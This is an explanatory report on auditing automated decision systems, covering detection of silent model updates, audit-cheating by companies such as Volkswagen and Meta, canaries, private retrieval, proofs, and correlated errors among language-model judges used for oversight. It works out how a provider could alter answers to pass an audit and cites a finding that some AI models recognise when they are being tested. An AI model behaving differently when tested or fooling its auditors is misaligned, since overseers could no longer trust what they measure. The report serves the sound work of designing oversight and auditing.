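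A program that never changes can become unlawful because the people applying change. Suppose again that the program looks only at debts, approving 80% of applicants with low debts and 30% of the rest. At the time of the audit, 60% of group A's applicants and 50% of group B's have low debts, so the program approves 60% of group A and 55% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.92. Then a large employer closes, and most of the people who lose their jobs belong to group B. The share of group B's applicants with low debts falls to 30%, their approval rate falls to 45%, and the ratio drops to 0.75. In a state that enforces disparate-impact rules, the bank may now have to justify its reliance on debts, and it is breaking the law if it can't.

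The law can change too. A car that keeps to 50 km/h starts speeding on the day the city lowers the limit to 30.

A program's surroundings also include other software. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, imagines a hospital where one program estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another monitors patients on the ward after surgery, using that estimate to adjust how readily it raises an alarm. The first program's provider recalibrates it on data from newer patients, which makes it more accurate for the elderly. The ward program now receives scores with a different meaning and may perform worse, although its own provider has changed nothing.

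### Re-running the same cases

An auditor can detect many changes to a program without seeing inside it:

1. During the audit, the auditor draws 1,000 cases at random from the audit set, sends them to the program and stores the answers.
2. The auditor keeps the cases secret, so that the provider can't preserve the old answers to those cases alone.
3. The auditor sends them again on a schedule, such as every week, and after every announced update.
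4. If any answer differs, the auditor looks for the cause and decides whether to repeat the full audit.

Suppose an update alters 0.5% of the bank's decisions, and the program always gives the same answer to the same application. Each random case has a 99.5% chance of being unaffected. The chance that all 1,000 are unaffected, so that the auditor misses the update, is

0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0067, or about 0.7%

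Smaller changes are much easier to miss:

| Share of decisions altered | Chance that 1,000 cases miss it | Cases needed to cut that chance to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Under 0.01% | 460 |
| 0.5% | 0.7% | 920 |
| 0.1% | 37% | 4,600 |
| 0.05% | 61% | 9,200 |

This check is far more sensitive than a second audit. If the two groups are the same size and all the altered decisions are new refusals in group B, that group's approval rate falls from 45% to 44%. An audit with 7,000 cases and a margin of five points could not detect a drop that small. But a changed answer shows only that something changed, and the new version may well be fairer.

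An auditor who re-runs the same cases every week will never detect an update that leaves the answers to those cases unchanged. It is better to store the answers to 5,000 cases at the start and send a different 1,000 each week. An update that alters 0.1% of decisions would then have a 37% chance of going undetected in the first batch but only a 0.7% chance of going undetected in all five. The provider would also see each case less often, which makes the cases harder to recognise. Adding applicants who only just passed or failed would also help, since a small change to the model will affect them first.

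The method fails if the provider recognises the cases and sends them to the old version. It can also raise false alarms if the program uses information that changes by itself, such as the date or the current interest rate. The auditor needs to hold those inputs fixed or record them with each answer.

Re-running cases can't detect a change in the applicants, because the test applicants stay the same. For that, the auditor needs a runtime monitor that follows the bank's real decisions. Comparing the two results helps to locate the change:

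| Answers to the stored cases | Approval rates among real applicants | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | No change large enough to detect |
| Different | Same | The program changed, with little effect on the overall rates |
| Same | Different | The applicants or their circumstances changed, or the provider recognised the test |
| Different | Different | The program changed, and the applicants may have changed too |

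### Programs that give random answers

A language model may approve an application in the morning and refuse the same one in the afternoon. If it approves a borderline applicant 70% of the time, two requests for that applicant will get different answers 42% of the time, even without an update. The auditor therefore has to compare the whole pattern of answers before and after an update, not single answers.

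*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a way to check whether a service runs the same model as a trusted reference, such as a published model or the same service on an earlier date. The auditor sends the same prompts to both many times, and a program measures how closely the answers match, position by position. If both run the same model, answers from different sources should match about as closely as answers from the same source. To find out how large a difference chance could produce, the auditor repeatedly shuffles all the answers together, splits them into two groups and recalculates the difference.

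In simulations with about ten answers per prompt, the median chance of detecting an alteration, such as compressing the model to save money, was 77.4%. The researchers then tested 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and each test cost less than $1. Eleven of the services gave a different pattern of answers from the models Meta had released.

A one-dollar test is expensive to run every hour. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, reduced the cost by using the probabilities that some services report for the model's next word or word fragment. Their program sends the letter "x", asks for one fragment in reply and compares the average probabilities over time. In controlled tests, it detected changes as small as one step of further training. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, hourly checks for a year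 would cost $0.14, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues.

Only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, reported these probabilities. The 2026 paper describes a method that needs only the model's answers. It looks for prompts on which two words are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice. Even at its least random setting, the model switches between the two words. A tiny change to the model is enough to break the tie, and the auditor then sees only one of them.

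An unchanged model can also produce the same word several times in a row. If the two words are equally likely, three requests will all give the same word a quarter of the time. The researchers therefore used five prompts, so that this would happen on all five only about once in 1,000 days of testing (0.25⁵), and counted a change only if it lasted at least four days. An auditor who raises an alarm at the first suspicious result has to account for repeated testing, as a runtime monitor does.

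*DiFR* (2025), a paper on verifying which model produced an answer, contrasts tests of this kind with checks that fix the random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. If the provider uses an agreed seed, the auditor can go back to comparing individual answers, although differences between computers still cause small variations.

These tests pick up changes in hardware and software as well as in the model, and don't show which of them changed. Providers can also block the tests. In September 2025 Chauvin and Le Merrer's team found that OpenAI had begun refusing requests sent through OpenRouter for fewer than 16 fragments of output from its GPT-4.1 models. OpenAI still accepted such requests when they were sent to it directly, and nothing suggests that the rule was aimed at auditors.

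### Version records

A cooperative provider can make the auditor's work much easier by keeping a record of every version. For each release, it stores the model file's fingerprint with the date, the training data and the test results. An oversight program then compares that fingerprint with the one the bank logs for each loan decision. If each entry in the record also contains a fingerprint of the previous entry, changing an old entry breaks every later link. The auditor should keep a copy of the latest entry, because the provider could otherwise rebuild the whole chain.

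The record has to cover more than the model, because lowering the passing score in a settings file could change thousands of decisions without changing the model's fingerprint. Elon Musk's company xAI had a similar problem in 2025, when someone altered the standing instructions of its chatbot Grok three times. According to Chauvin and colleagues, the company blamed two of the changes on rogue employees and one on a bad update. A fingerprint of Grok's weights alone would not have revealed any of them.

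A fingerprint also doesn't prove which file the bank's computers used. The bank could log the approved model's fingerprint and run another model. Zero-knowledge proofs can tie an answer to a particular model, but each proof takes several minutes for a language model with 13 billion weights. Re-running stored cases is a cross-check that takes less computation. If the answers differ while the fingerprint stays the same, the record is incomplete or false.

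### When European law requires a new assessment

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must assess whether it meets the Act's requirements before putting it on the market. A *substantial modification* afterwards requires a new assessment. According to Schnurr, this is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which it was assessed. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as an example.

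The European Commission's *Article 43* exempts changes to systems that keep learning if the provider determined the changes in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The Commission's online text of the article does not yet include the July 2026 amendments, so a provider should check the current wording. The provider of a loan program carries out the assessment without an outside body, so it is the first to judge whether its own update is substantial.

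It is hard to tell whether an ordinary update is a substantial modification. Schnurr considers a retailer that buys a program to rank job applicants. The retailer might regularly retrain it on the last twelve months of applications, which could shift its accuracy for different groups, or change the scoring weights through a menu the vendor supplied. The vendor might also replace the language model inside. The answer depends in each case on what the first assessment anticipated. If the retailer makes a substantial modification, it takes on the provider's duties. The bank would also take on those duties if it retrained its loan program beyond the planned limits.

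Providers therefore have a reason to describe future changes broadly in the first assessment. Schnurr recommends clearer criteria, lists of examples and, where possible, numerical thresholds. The Commission was still preparing guidelines in June 2026. Its Joint Research Centre has discussed how to decide when a modified general-purpose model counts as a new one, including by comparing the two versions' answers to the same questions. This is close to the method of stored cases, though someone still has to decide how many answers must differ for the model to count as new.

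The definition covers only changes to the system. If the bank's ratio falls to 0.75 because an employer closed, no substantial modification has taken place. In the hospital, the update to the first program might fit its provider's plan, and nobody modified the ward program. Neither program might therefore need a new assessment, even if patients were at greater risk. Providers would have to catch such problems through the monitoring that the Act separately requires after sale.

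The exemption for high-risk systems already on the market also covers later copies of an unchanged design. The European Union clarified in its 2026 amendment that the exemption depends on when the provider first sold that type and model. If one bank buys a loan program in November 2027, the provider can sell identical copies to other banks in 2030 without meeting the new duties. This encourages providers to launch early and discourages them from redesigning their systems. Discrimination law still applies to exempt programs.

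### Changes approved in advance

In 2022, Congress gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the power to approve some future changes to a medical device along with the device itself. The manufacturer submits a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can release updates that follow it without a new application.

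A similar plan for the bank's program might let the provider retrain it every quarter on new repayment data, using the same inputs. The provider could release each new version only if defaults were no higher and the impact ratio on a fixed audit set had not fallen. An oversight program could check both conditions before each release. Adding zip code as an input would be outside the plan and require a new review.

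The plan needs to name the version that each update is compared with. If it allows the ratio to fall by up to 0.01 from the previous version, eight quarterly updates could lower the ratio from 0.85 to 0.77 with every release inside the limit. Comparing each update with the version first approved would stop the second of these updates, because the total drop would then be 0.02.

### Yearly audits and frequent updates

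The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to pay for an audit every year, and New York City requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools. Marino and Lane doubt that human assessors can keep up. They give no figures for how often systems change, but tests of language-model services give some idea.

Chauvin and colleagues (2025) checked 189 services hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. Rates ranged from 2.2 a year at Fireworks to none at OpenAI. If changes came at random and at the same rate for every service, 58% of services would change at least once between two yearly audits. The researchers could not confirm most of the changes. Two of the providers they asked declined to give details, and two did not reply. In the 2026 study, 8 of 53 services changed within 23 days, or about 2.4 changes per service per year.

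A bank's credit model may change less often than these services, but the bank could still re-run stored cases every week at little cost. It could then pay for a full audit at least once a year, and also whenever the model's answers or the live approval rates changed.

Changes to a live system can also undermine research. During the 2020 study of Facebook and political polarisation, the algorithm changed without notice, according to *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*. The researchers, working with Facebook, had moved some users to a chronological feed around the US presidential election and compared them with users who kept the usual one. Meanwhile, Facebook's emergency measures against misinformation affected the usual feed. The comparison may therefore have little bearing on the feed people saw in an ordinary month. If the researchers could have used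 the algorithm to rank the same stored posts every day, they could have dated the change and analysed the weeks before and after it separately.

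## Companies that cheat the audit

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that detected official emissions tests. The software turned the emissions controls fully on during a test and weakened them in ordinary driving, when some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The software detected a test from the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had run and the air pressure, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*.

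Repeating the laboratory test would not have exposed the software, because the cars would have passed again. Regulators began to investigate when an independent analysis by West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, cast doubt on the cars' emissions. Volkswagen admitted the cheating when the regulators demanded an explanation, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. The EPA then began testing new diesel models with procedures designed to reveal such software. Those tests led directly to further allegations about Volkswagen's larger engines, according to an EPA press release reposted by ScienceBlog. In 2017 the company agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay $4.3 billion, as the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* announced.

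In July 2026 the English High Court took a narrow view of such software in a case about other carmakers. Mondaq's *Dieselgate England* (2026) reports that claimants must prove a device's purpose was to make the car behave differently when it recognised the test, and predicts appeals. By that reasoning, a company would probably not be cheating if its system merely happened to do better on test cases than on real ones.

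Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, used another method in Japan. Jeff Horwitz of Reuters described it on 31 December 2025 from internal company documents, in an article reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. In 2024 Japanese regulators were angry about scam advertisements, and Meta feared they would make it verify every advertiser's identity. Meta estimated that verifying advertisers worldwide would cost about $2 billion, and that blocking unverified ones could cost it up to 4.8% of its revenue.

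Japan's regulators judged Meta by searching its Ad Library, a public database of the ads on its platforms. Meta's staff found out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan used to search the database for scams. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent, which they described as making such ads "not findable" for regulators, investigators and journalists. After a few months, the searches returned no scam ads for four days in a row. A prominent legislator praised the improvement, and Japan did not impose the rules Meta feared. Meta then added the tactic to a "playbook" for other countries.

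Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said this was not misleading because the company removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. The deletions protected some users, but staff had found the ads by copying the searches that regulators were likely to make, so regulators could no longer learn much about the other ads from a clean search.

Taiwan instead made large platforms verify all advertisers, and its digital ministry built an AI system to scan ads on Meta's platform. The ministry says investment-scam ads fell by 96%, but it also introduced a reporting portal and other measures, so the scanner can't account for the whole drop.

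### How few answers the bank would have to change

A bank could copy Volkswagen by giving the auditor different answers from those it gives customers. Suppose the imaginary bank has a true parity gap of 0.15, and its supervisor allows at most 0.10. The supervisor sends 8,000 applications, half from each group, which is enough to measure the gap to within about 0.02 by the usual survey formula.

Godinot and colleagues calculate in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* how many answers the bank would have to alter:

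altered answers ≥ (true gap − allowed gap) × size of the smaller group

Changing one answer moves one group's approval rate by 1 divided by that group's size, so it moves the gap by at most 1 divided by the size of the smaller group. Each group here has 4,000 applications, so the bank must change at least 0.05 × 4,000 = 200 answers to move the gap by 0.05.

In this case too, 200 altered answers are enough. The program actually approves 2,400 applicants from group A and 1,800 from group B. If the bank reports 200 of group B's refusals as approvals, the group's approval rate rises to 2,000 out of 4,000, or 50%, and the gap falls to exactly 0.10. The impact ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.83, which would also pass the four-fifths benchmark. The bank has altered only 2.5% of its answers, and it can choose applicants who only just failed so that none of the changes looks odd.

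Cheating is easier when one group is small. If only 800 of the 8,000 applications came from group B, the bank could hide the same excess by changing 40 answers. An auditor who expects cheating should therefore send equal numbers from each group, even if one group is much smaller among real applicants. The parity gap compares the two groups' rates, so equal numbers don't distort it as long as the cases within each group are realistic.

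### Planting cases with known answers

An auditor can catch altered answers by using canaries, which are cases where the auditor already knows the program's true answer. For example, customers who applied for a loan in the ordinary way could give the auditor their applications and the bank's decisions. If the bank refused a customer in March and tells the auditor in June that its program approves the same application, the auditor has reason to suspect cheating. But the bank may have updated the program in between, so the auditor has to check the version records before accusing anyone.

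Suppose the auditor plants 50 canaries, and the bank fails to recognise each one with a probability of 80%. The bank alters 2.5% of the answers, so the chance that it alters any given canary is 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.02. The chance that at least one of the 50 exposes the bank is

1 − (1 − 0.02)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

About 150 canaries would raise this from 80% to 95%. But the 80% may be optimistic for a lender. The bank has its past customers' applications on file, so it could check the audit set against its records and avoid altering its answers for the applications it recognizes. If it did this without error, old applications would be useless as canaries, however many the auditor planted. After the bank has answered the audit set, the auditor could instead have testers submit some of the same cases as new customers, if the testers can pass the bank's identity and credit checks.

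### Hiding which cases count

Godinot and colleagues propose making the bank answer far more cases than the auditor will use, without telling it which ones matter. They use *private information retrieval*, a cryptographic method for looking up an entry in someone else's database without revealing which entry. At the bank, it would work as follows:

1. The bank and the auditor agree on a pool of 40,000 applications, half from each group, that resembles the bank's real applicants.
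2. The bank runs its program on the whole pool and stores the answers in a table. It sends the auditor a short code calculated from the table, which would reveal any later change.
3. The auditor picks 8,000 of the applications at random, again half from each group, and retrieves their answers through encrypted requests.
4. The auditor calculates the gap and compares the canaries with their known answers.

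The encrypted requests rely on a kind of encryption that lets a computer add and multiply numbers without being able to read them. Suppose the table holds only four answers, 1, 0, 1 and 0, where 1 means approved, and the auditor wants the third. The auditor sends the list 0, 0, 1, 0, with each number encrypted so that the bank can't tell the 1 from the zeros. The bank's computer multiplies each answer by the matching encrypted number and adds up the results:

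(1 × 0) + (0 × 0) + (1 × 1) + (0 × 0) = 1

The result is still encrypted, and only the auditor can decrypt it. The bank used all four answers in the calculation, so it learns nothing about which one the auditor wanted.

This adds little overhead for yes-or-no decisions. The bank's 40,000 answers would take up about 5 kilobytes. In the smallest database the researchers tested, which was about 25 times larger, one retrieval took around a thousandth of a second, so 8,000 would take less than ten seconds after the initial setup. The bank also has to run its program on five times as many applications, which is a small burden for a credit model but could be a large one for a language model that needs a lot of computing power.

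### What the bank would have to do then

The bank can no longer change just the answers that count. It has to lower the gap in the whole pool, and because a random set of 8,000 could show a larger gap than the pool does, it needs a safety margin. If it wants a 95% chance of passing, it accepts a risk of 0.05, and the formula for the margin is

√( 2 × ln(4 ÷ 0.05) ÷ 4,000 ) ≈ 0.0468

Here 4,000 is the number of audited applications in the smaller group. The bank then has to reduce the gap by the 0.05 excess plus this margin, in a pool with 20,000 applications from each group:

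(0.05 + 0.0468) × 20,000 ≈ 1,937 altered answers

That is 4.8% of the pool, almost twice the share the bank had to alter when it knew the audit set. The chance of catching it with 50 canaries rises from about 64% to 86%.

The theorem behind the formula shows that 1,937 alterations are enough for the bank to pass with 95% confidence, but not that the bank needs that many. The margin comes from a cautious inequality, and the usual survey formula gives a smaller margin of about 0.016. With that margin, the bank would have to alter about 1,330 answers, and the canaries would catch it about 74% of the time. For an even chance of passing, the bank could alter only 1,000 answers, or 2.5% of the pool. The chance of detection would again be 64%, the same as if the auditor had hidden nothing.

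An auditor could also skip the cryptography and plant 100 canaries in the original audit set, and this would catch the bank 87% of the time. Private retrieval is worth the trouble when canaries are hard to find. Using it with 100 canaries and 1,330 alterations would raise the chance of detection to about 93%.

The researchers applied their formulas to models they had trained on three public datasets: credit card customers, criminal defendants scored by COMPAS, and a day's posts on Twitter, some of them hateful. They assumed the provider wanted to hide half of its gap and have an 80% chance of passing the audit. The table shows four of their seven settings, each with 50 canaries. The detection figures are calculated, because nobody tried to cheat a real audit.

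| Dataset and groups compared | True gap | Altered answers, ordinary audit | Altered answers, private retrieval | Detection, ordinary audit | Detection, private retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 0.164 | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| COMPAS, gender | 0.148 | 20 | 79 | 44% | 68% |
| Credit cards, gender | 0.028 | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Twitter posts, language | 0.008 | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

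The method fails on the Twitter posts. The gap there is less than one percentage point, and the smallest group makes up only 8% of the pool, so the provider has to alter 26 of 36,450 answers. The auditor would need about 1,200 canaries for a 50% chance of catching one. This may not matter much when the hidden gap is so small, but the bank could hide a serious gap almost as easily if the auditor had few cases from group B.

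The other results may be too favourable. In the researchers' figures, the safety margin was larger than the allowed gap in all seven settings, so no provider could have reached the target in their formula. They instead counted the changes needed to remove the gap completely. A provider that only wanted a good chance of passing could alter fewer answers, and canaries would catch it less often.

The bank also knows the whole pool, so it could answer all 40,000 applications with a fairer program and keep using the old one for its customers. Canaries would often reveal the switch if the bank couldn't recognise them. A stronger method would run the bank's program on encrypted applications, which would remove the need for a shared pool, but it is much slower and often requires changes to the model.

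### Methods that need less or more help from the company

Private retrieval works only if the bank agrees to it or the law requires it. Auditors have alternatives that need less cooperation, and others that need much more:

| Method | What the company has to do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Private retrieval | Answer the whole pool and run the retrieval software | Extra answers from the company's program |
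| Secret labelled data | Answer the auditor's cases | Collecting correct answers and keeping them secret |
| Auditors posing as customers | Nothing | Realistic identities, accounts and applications |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Fix its model in advance and compute proofs | Heavy computing, paid for by the company |
| Secure hardware | Run its model on special chips | The hardware, and trust in its manufacturer |

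#### Secret labelled data

An auditor who knows the right answers to some cases can check whether the company's answers are plausible. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a social media post that a moderation system clearly ought to leave up. The auditor collects many such cases and checks that the gap between groups is small enough and that the company's answers contain no more errors than a good system should make. A company that alters its answers to hide a gap usually adds errors, and hiding a larger gap adds more.

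The auditor must keep the cases secret. The researchers prove that a company can always find answers that look both fair and honest if it knows what the auditor expects. A public dataset is therefore a poor basis for this check.

Lending is a difficult case for the method because the right decision depends on whether the applicant would repay. Suppose the auditor somehow knew this for all 8,000 applicants, the bank's real program was wrong about 20% of them, and the auditor allowed an error rate of up to 22%. If none of the 200 applicants the bank falsely reported as approved would have repaid, its reported error rate would rise to 22.5%, and the auditor would catch the bank. If half of them would have repaid, the false reports would correct 100 mistakes and add 100 new ones, so the rate would stay at 20%. The bank would naturally choose the refused applicants who seemed most likely to repay.

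#### Auditors posing as customers

A company can't give auditors special answers if it can't tell them from customers. Regulators often have to announce an audit in advance, according to Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, so auditors may have to start posing as customers before the notice or continue after the official audit ends. Posing as customers would not have been enough in Japan, where Meta tracked the most popular searches and didn't need to know who had made them. The regulators would have done better to vary their search terms or ask volunteers to record the ads they saw.

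A model may also behave differently during a test even if no one at the company planned it. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that some recent AI models often recognise when they are being tested.

When several consumer groups combine their counts, one of them might secretly work for the bank. Suppose the honest groups report 1,000 applicants from group B, of whom the bank approved 450. A dishonest group adds 100 invented applicants, all approved. This raises the approval rate from 45% to 50% (550 of 1,100) and shrinks the measured gap from 15 points to 10.

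*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* shows that a few dishonest auditors can make an unfair model appear fair. With 20 honest auditors, the measured gap was 0.23. Two dishonest auditors moved it into the range that counted as fair, and a third pushed it past zero, although each false report was no larger than the largest honest one. As a defence, the researchers make every auditor send the same number of queries in each of many rounds, and give less weight to auditors whose reports are inconsistent with their earlier ones. In their tests, no moderately or very unfair model passed as fair, even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest. The researchers assumed that the dishonest auditors didn't coordinate, which seems unlikely if the same company is paying them all.

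#### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For an audit, the bank would give the auditor a fingerprint of its model. For each application, the bank's software would rewrite the model's calculation as additions and multiplications, using lookup tables for steps that don't fit that form. It would then produce a proof that a model with that fingerprint gave the reported answer. The auditor could check the proof without seeing the model's weights. The bank could not produce a valid proof for a refusal reported as an approval, so the auditor would detect a change to even one of the 200 answers.

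The method takes a lot of computing time for large language models. At five minutes a proof, one computer would need four weeks to produce 8,000 proofs. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) recommends full proofs for audits on demand, where both secrecy and certainty matter, and describes methods that need less computation for checking a continuous stream of decisions. In one of these, the company records all its answers in a form it can't change later, and proves only a random sample. If the bank used another program for 250 of 10,000 decisions and had to prove a random 1% of the 10,000, the auditor would have a 92% chance of catching it.

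A proof doesn't show which program a company uses for its customers unless it also covers the decisions made about them. It also doesn't show whether the program is lawful. Scaramuzza and colleagues treat proofs as evidence that an auditor still has to assess against the law.

#### Secure hardware

Some processors have a sealed area that even the computer's owner can't interfere with. The bank could run its program there, and the chip would sign a statement of which program and model produced each answer. This takes much less computing than a zero-knowledge proof, but the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer. The bank also has to install suitable machines, which Godinot and colleagues consider a serious limit on the method's use by regulators.

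Neither proofs nor sealed chips would have caught Volkswagen's emissions cheating. Its cars ran the same software in the laboratory and on the road, so a proof that the certified software was running would have been valid. An auditor also has to test the program in conditions it can't distinguish from ordinary use, or read its code for a rule that detects tests.

### Explanations and records that the company selects

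A company can mislead an auditor by choosing which explanations to give, without altering any answers. Researchers call this *fairwashing*. Like writing documentation to score well with a language model, it takes almost no resources.

Suppose the bank's program refuses everyone from five zip codes where most residents belong to group B. The bank tells one refused applicant that their debts are too high and another that their credit history is too short. Both statements may be true, but neither is the reason for the refusal. The auditor can test such explanations against the bank's decisions on other applicants. If the bank approved 300 applicants from other areas whose credit histories were just as short, the length of the history doesn't explain the refusal. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues point out that some methods for detecting misleading explanations rely on the company's own answers to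 decide what a normal explanation looks like. The company knows those answers, so it can prepare an explanation that passes.

Real records can mislead an auditor in the same way. If the bank approved 4,500 of 10,000 applicants from group B, it could give the auditor 2,000 of their files, including 1,100 approvals. The approval rate would appear to be 55% instead of 45%, even though every file was genuine and any canaries among them would match. The auditor should draw the sample from the full list of applications and check the length of that list against a record the bank doesn't control, such as a credit bureau's count of the reports it sold to the bank.

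## Errors of the oversight program and who checks it

An oversight program can flag an honest bank or pass a dishonest one even when nobody tampers with its data. Etzioni and Etzioni close *Keeping AI Legal* with the question "Who will guard the guardians?" and admit that they have no new answer. At best, they hope for an easy-to-find off-switch on every operational and oversight program. But people will use the switch only if they notice that the program is wrong, and its errors can be hard to see.

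### When most flags are wrong

Suppose a supervisor runs an oversight program on 1,000 lending systems, of which 50 break the law. The program correctly classifies 90% of the unlawful systems and 90% of the lawful ones. It flags 45 of the 50 unlawful systems, but also 95 of the 950 lawful ones. Only 45 of its 140 flags, or 32%, are correct.

That share depends heavily on how common violations are:

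| Unlawful systems per 1,000 | Unlawful systems flagged | Lawful systems flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| 50 | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 200 | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |

The program's maker could truthfully advertise 90% accuracy in every row. The supervisor rarely knows which row applies, because nobody has counted the unlawful systems.

Catching more unlawful systems would hardly increase the share of flags that are correct. If the program caught 49 of the 50 unlawful systems and still raised 95 false alarms, 34% of its flags would be correct. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% would raise that share above 80%.

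A supervisor who fined every flagged lender would punish about twice as many lawful lenders as unlawful ones. The flags are still useful for choosing which systems to inspect, because the 140 flagged systems would include 45 violations, while 140 chosen at random would include about seven. Supervisors should therefore investigate flagged lenders and decide each case on what the investigation finds.

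The inquiry needs fresh evidence, because running the same program again on the same files would mostly reproduce the same false alarms. A second check that was also right 90% of the time, and made its errors independently of the first, would confirm about 40 of the 45 correct flags and only about 10 of the 95 false ones. About 81% of the flags confirmed by both checks would be correct.

### Shared blind spots

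A supervisor might ask a second AI model to check the first one's verdicts. This works only if the models make different mistakes, and they often make the same ones.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how hundreds of models answered multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models from different companies. Buying a second checker from another company therefore helps less than one might expect.

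Shared errors also distort grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade another's, a wrong answer counted as right whenever both models had made the same mistake. This inflated the scores of models weaker than the grading model, especially those from the same company as the grading model.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models judge written answers from other models. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with similarity measured by how often two models gave the same answers beyond what their accuracy would explain. The average correlation was 0.84, and the link remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, against 67% of the answers from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama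 model had done better on a multiple-choice version of the questions, with 51% right against 41%. The researchers also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

If a provider drafts its compliance documents with a language model and the supervisor checks them with a similar one, the supervisor's model may overlook the same gaps as the provider's. The risk is probably smaller when a language model examines a credit model made of decision trees, because the two work quite differently.

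Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, and a standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

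9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and its best single member was right 71.8% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, although independent judges would be expected to all fail on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

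Newer work has found the same pattern with other judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, instruction style or random seed used in training did not remove their shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different type of automated judge.

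Models also tend to make the same mistakes on legal questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a supervisor would have had no way of knowing which model to believe. The models answered from memory, so an oversight program that can consult the statute may make fewer mistakes.

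If the second checker in the supervisor's case repeats 60% of the first one's false alarms, 57 lawful systems stay flagged. Even if it confirms all 45 correct flags, only 44% of the remaining flags are right, instead of 81%. The supervisor would do better to recount the approvals from the bank's log, send paired applications or interview loan officers than to have another model read the same file.

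### Testing the checker

Before a supervisor relies on an oversight program, someone has to measure its errors on cases with known answers. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) explains that reliability statistics calculated without known answers don't measure the LLM judge. A program that passed every system would be perfectly consistent but would miss every violation.

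The most direct way to test an oversight program is to plant violations for it to find. A tester copies lawful loan programs and alters some of the copies, for example by lowering the scores of applicants from five zip codes or deleting refusals from the log. The unaltered copies should include hard cases, such as a bank whose 15-point gap comes entirely from applicants' debts. The oversight program then examines all the copies with no sign of which ones the tester altered.

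Suppose the oversight program catches 90 of 100 unlawful programs in a test and wrongly flags 10 of 100 lawful ones. With so few lawful cases, its true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 5.5% to 17.4%. Among the supervisor's 950 lawful systems, that means between 52 and 165 false alarms, so the share of flags that are correct could be anywhere from 21% to 46%. With 1,000 lawful test cases and 100 false alarms, that range would narrow to between 28% and 36%, so testers need many lawful cases. The test also covers only the violations that testers think to plant.

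Real cases have no known correct answers, so the tester can compare the program's verdicts with those of people who haven't seen them. Manrique and colleagues did this when they used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to grade written legal answers against a rubric. A legal expert, helped by two students who checked every cited law, scored 323 of the same answers without seeing GPT-5.4's grades or knowing which model had written each answer.

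The results differed greatly by question. On whether an answer cited a wrong or non-existent law, GPT-5.4 agreed with the human raters in 91% of cases and produced no false positives. But it rated only 8.8% of the answers as useful to a practising lawyer, compared with 41.8% for the human raters. A single accuracy figure would have hidden this difference, so a tester should report error rates separately for each question the program answers.

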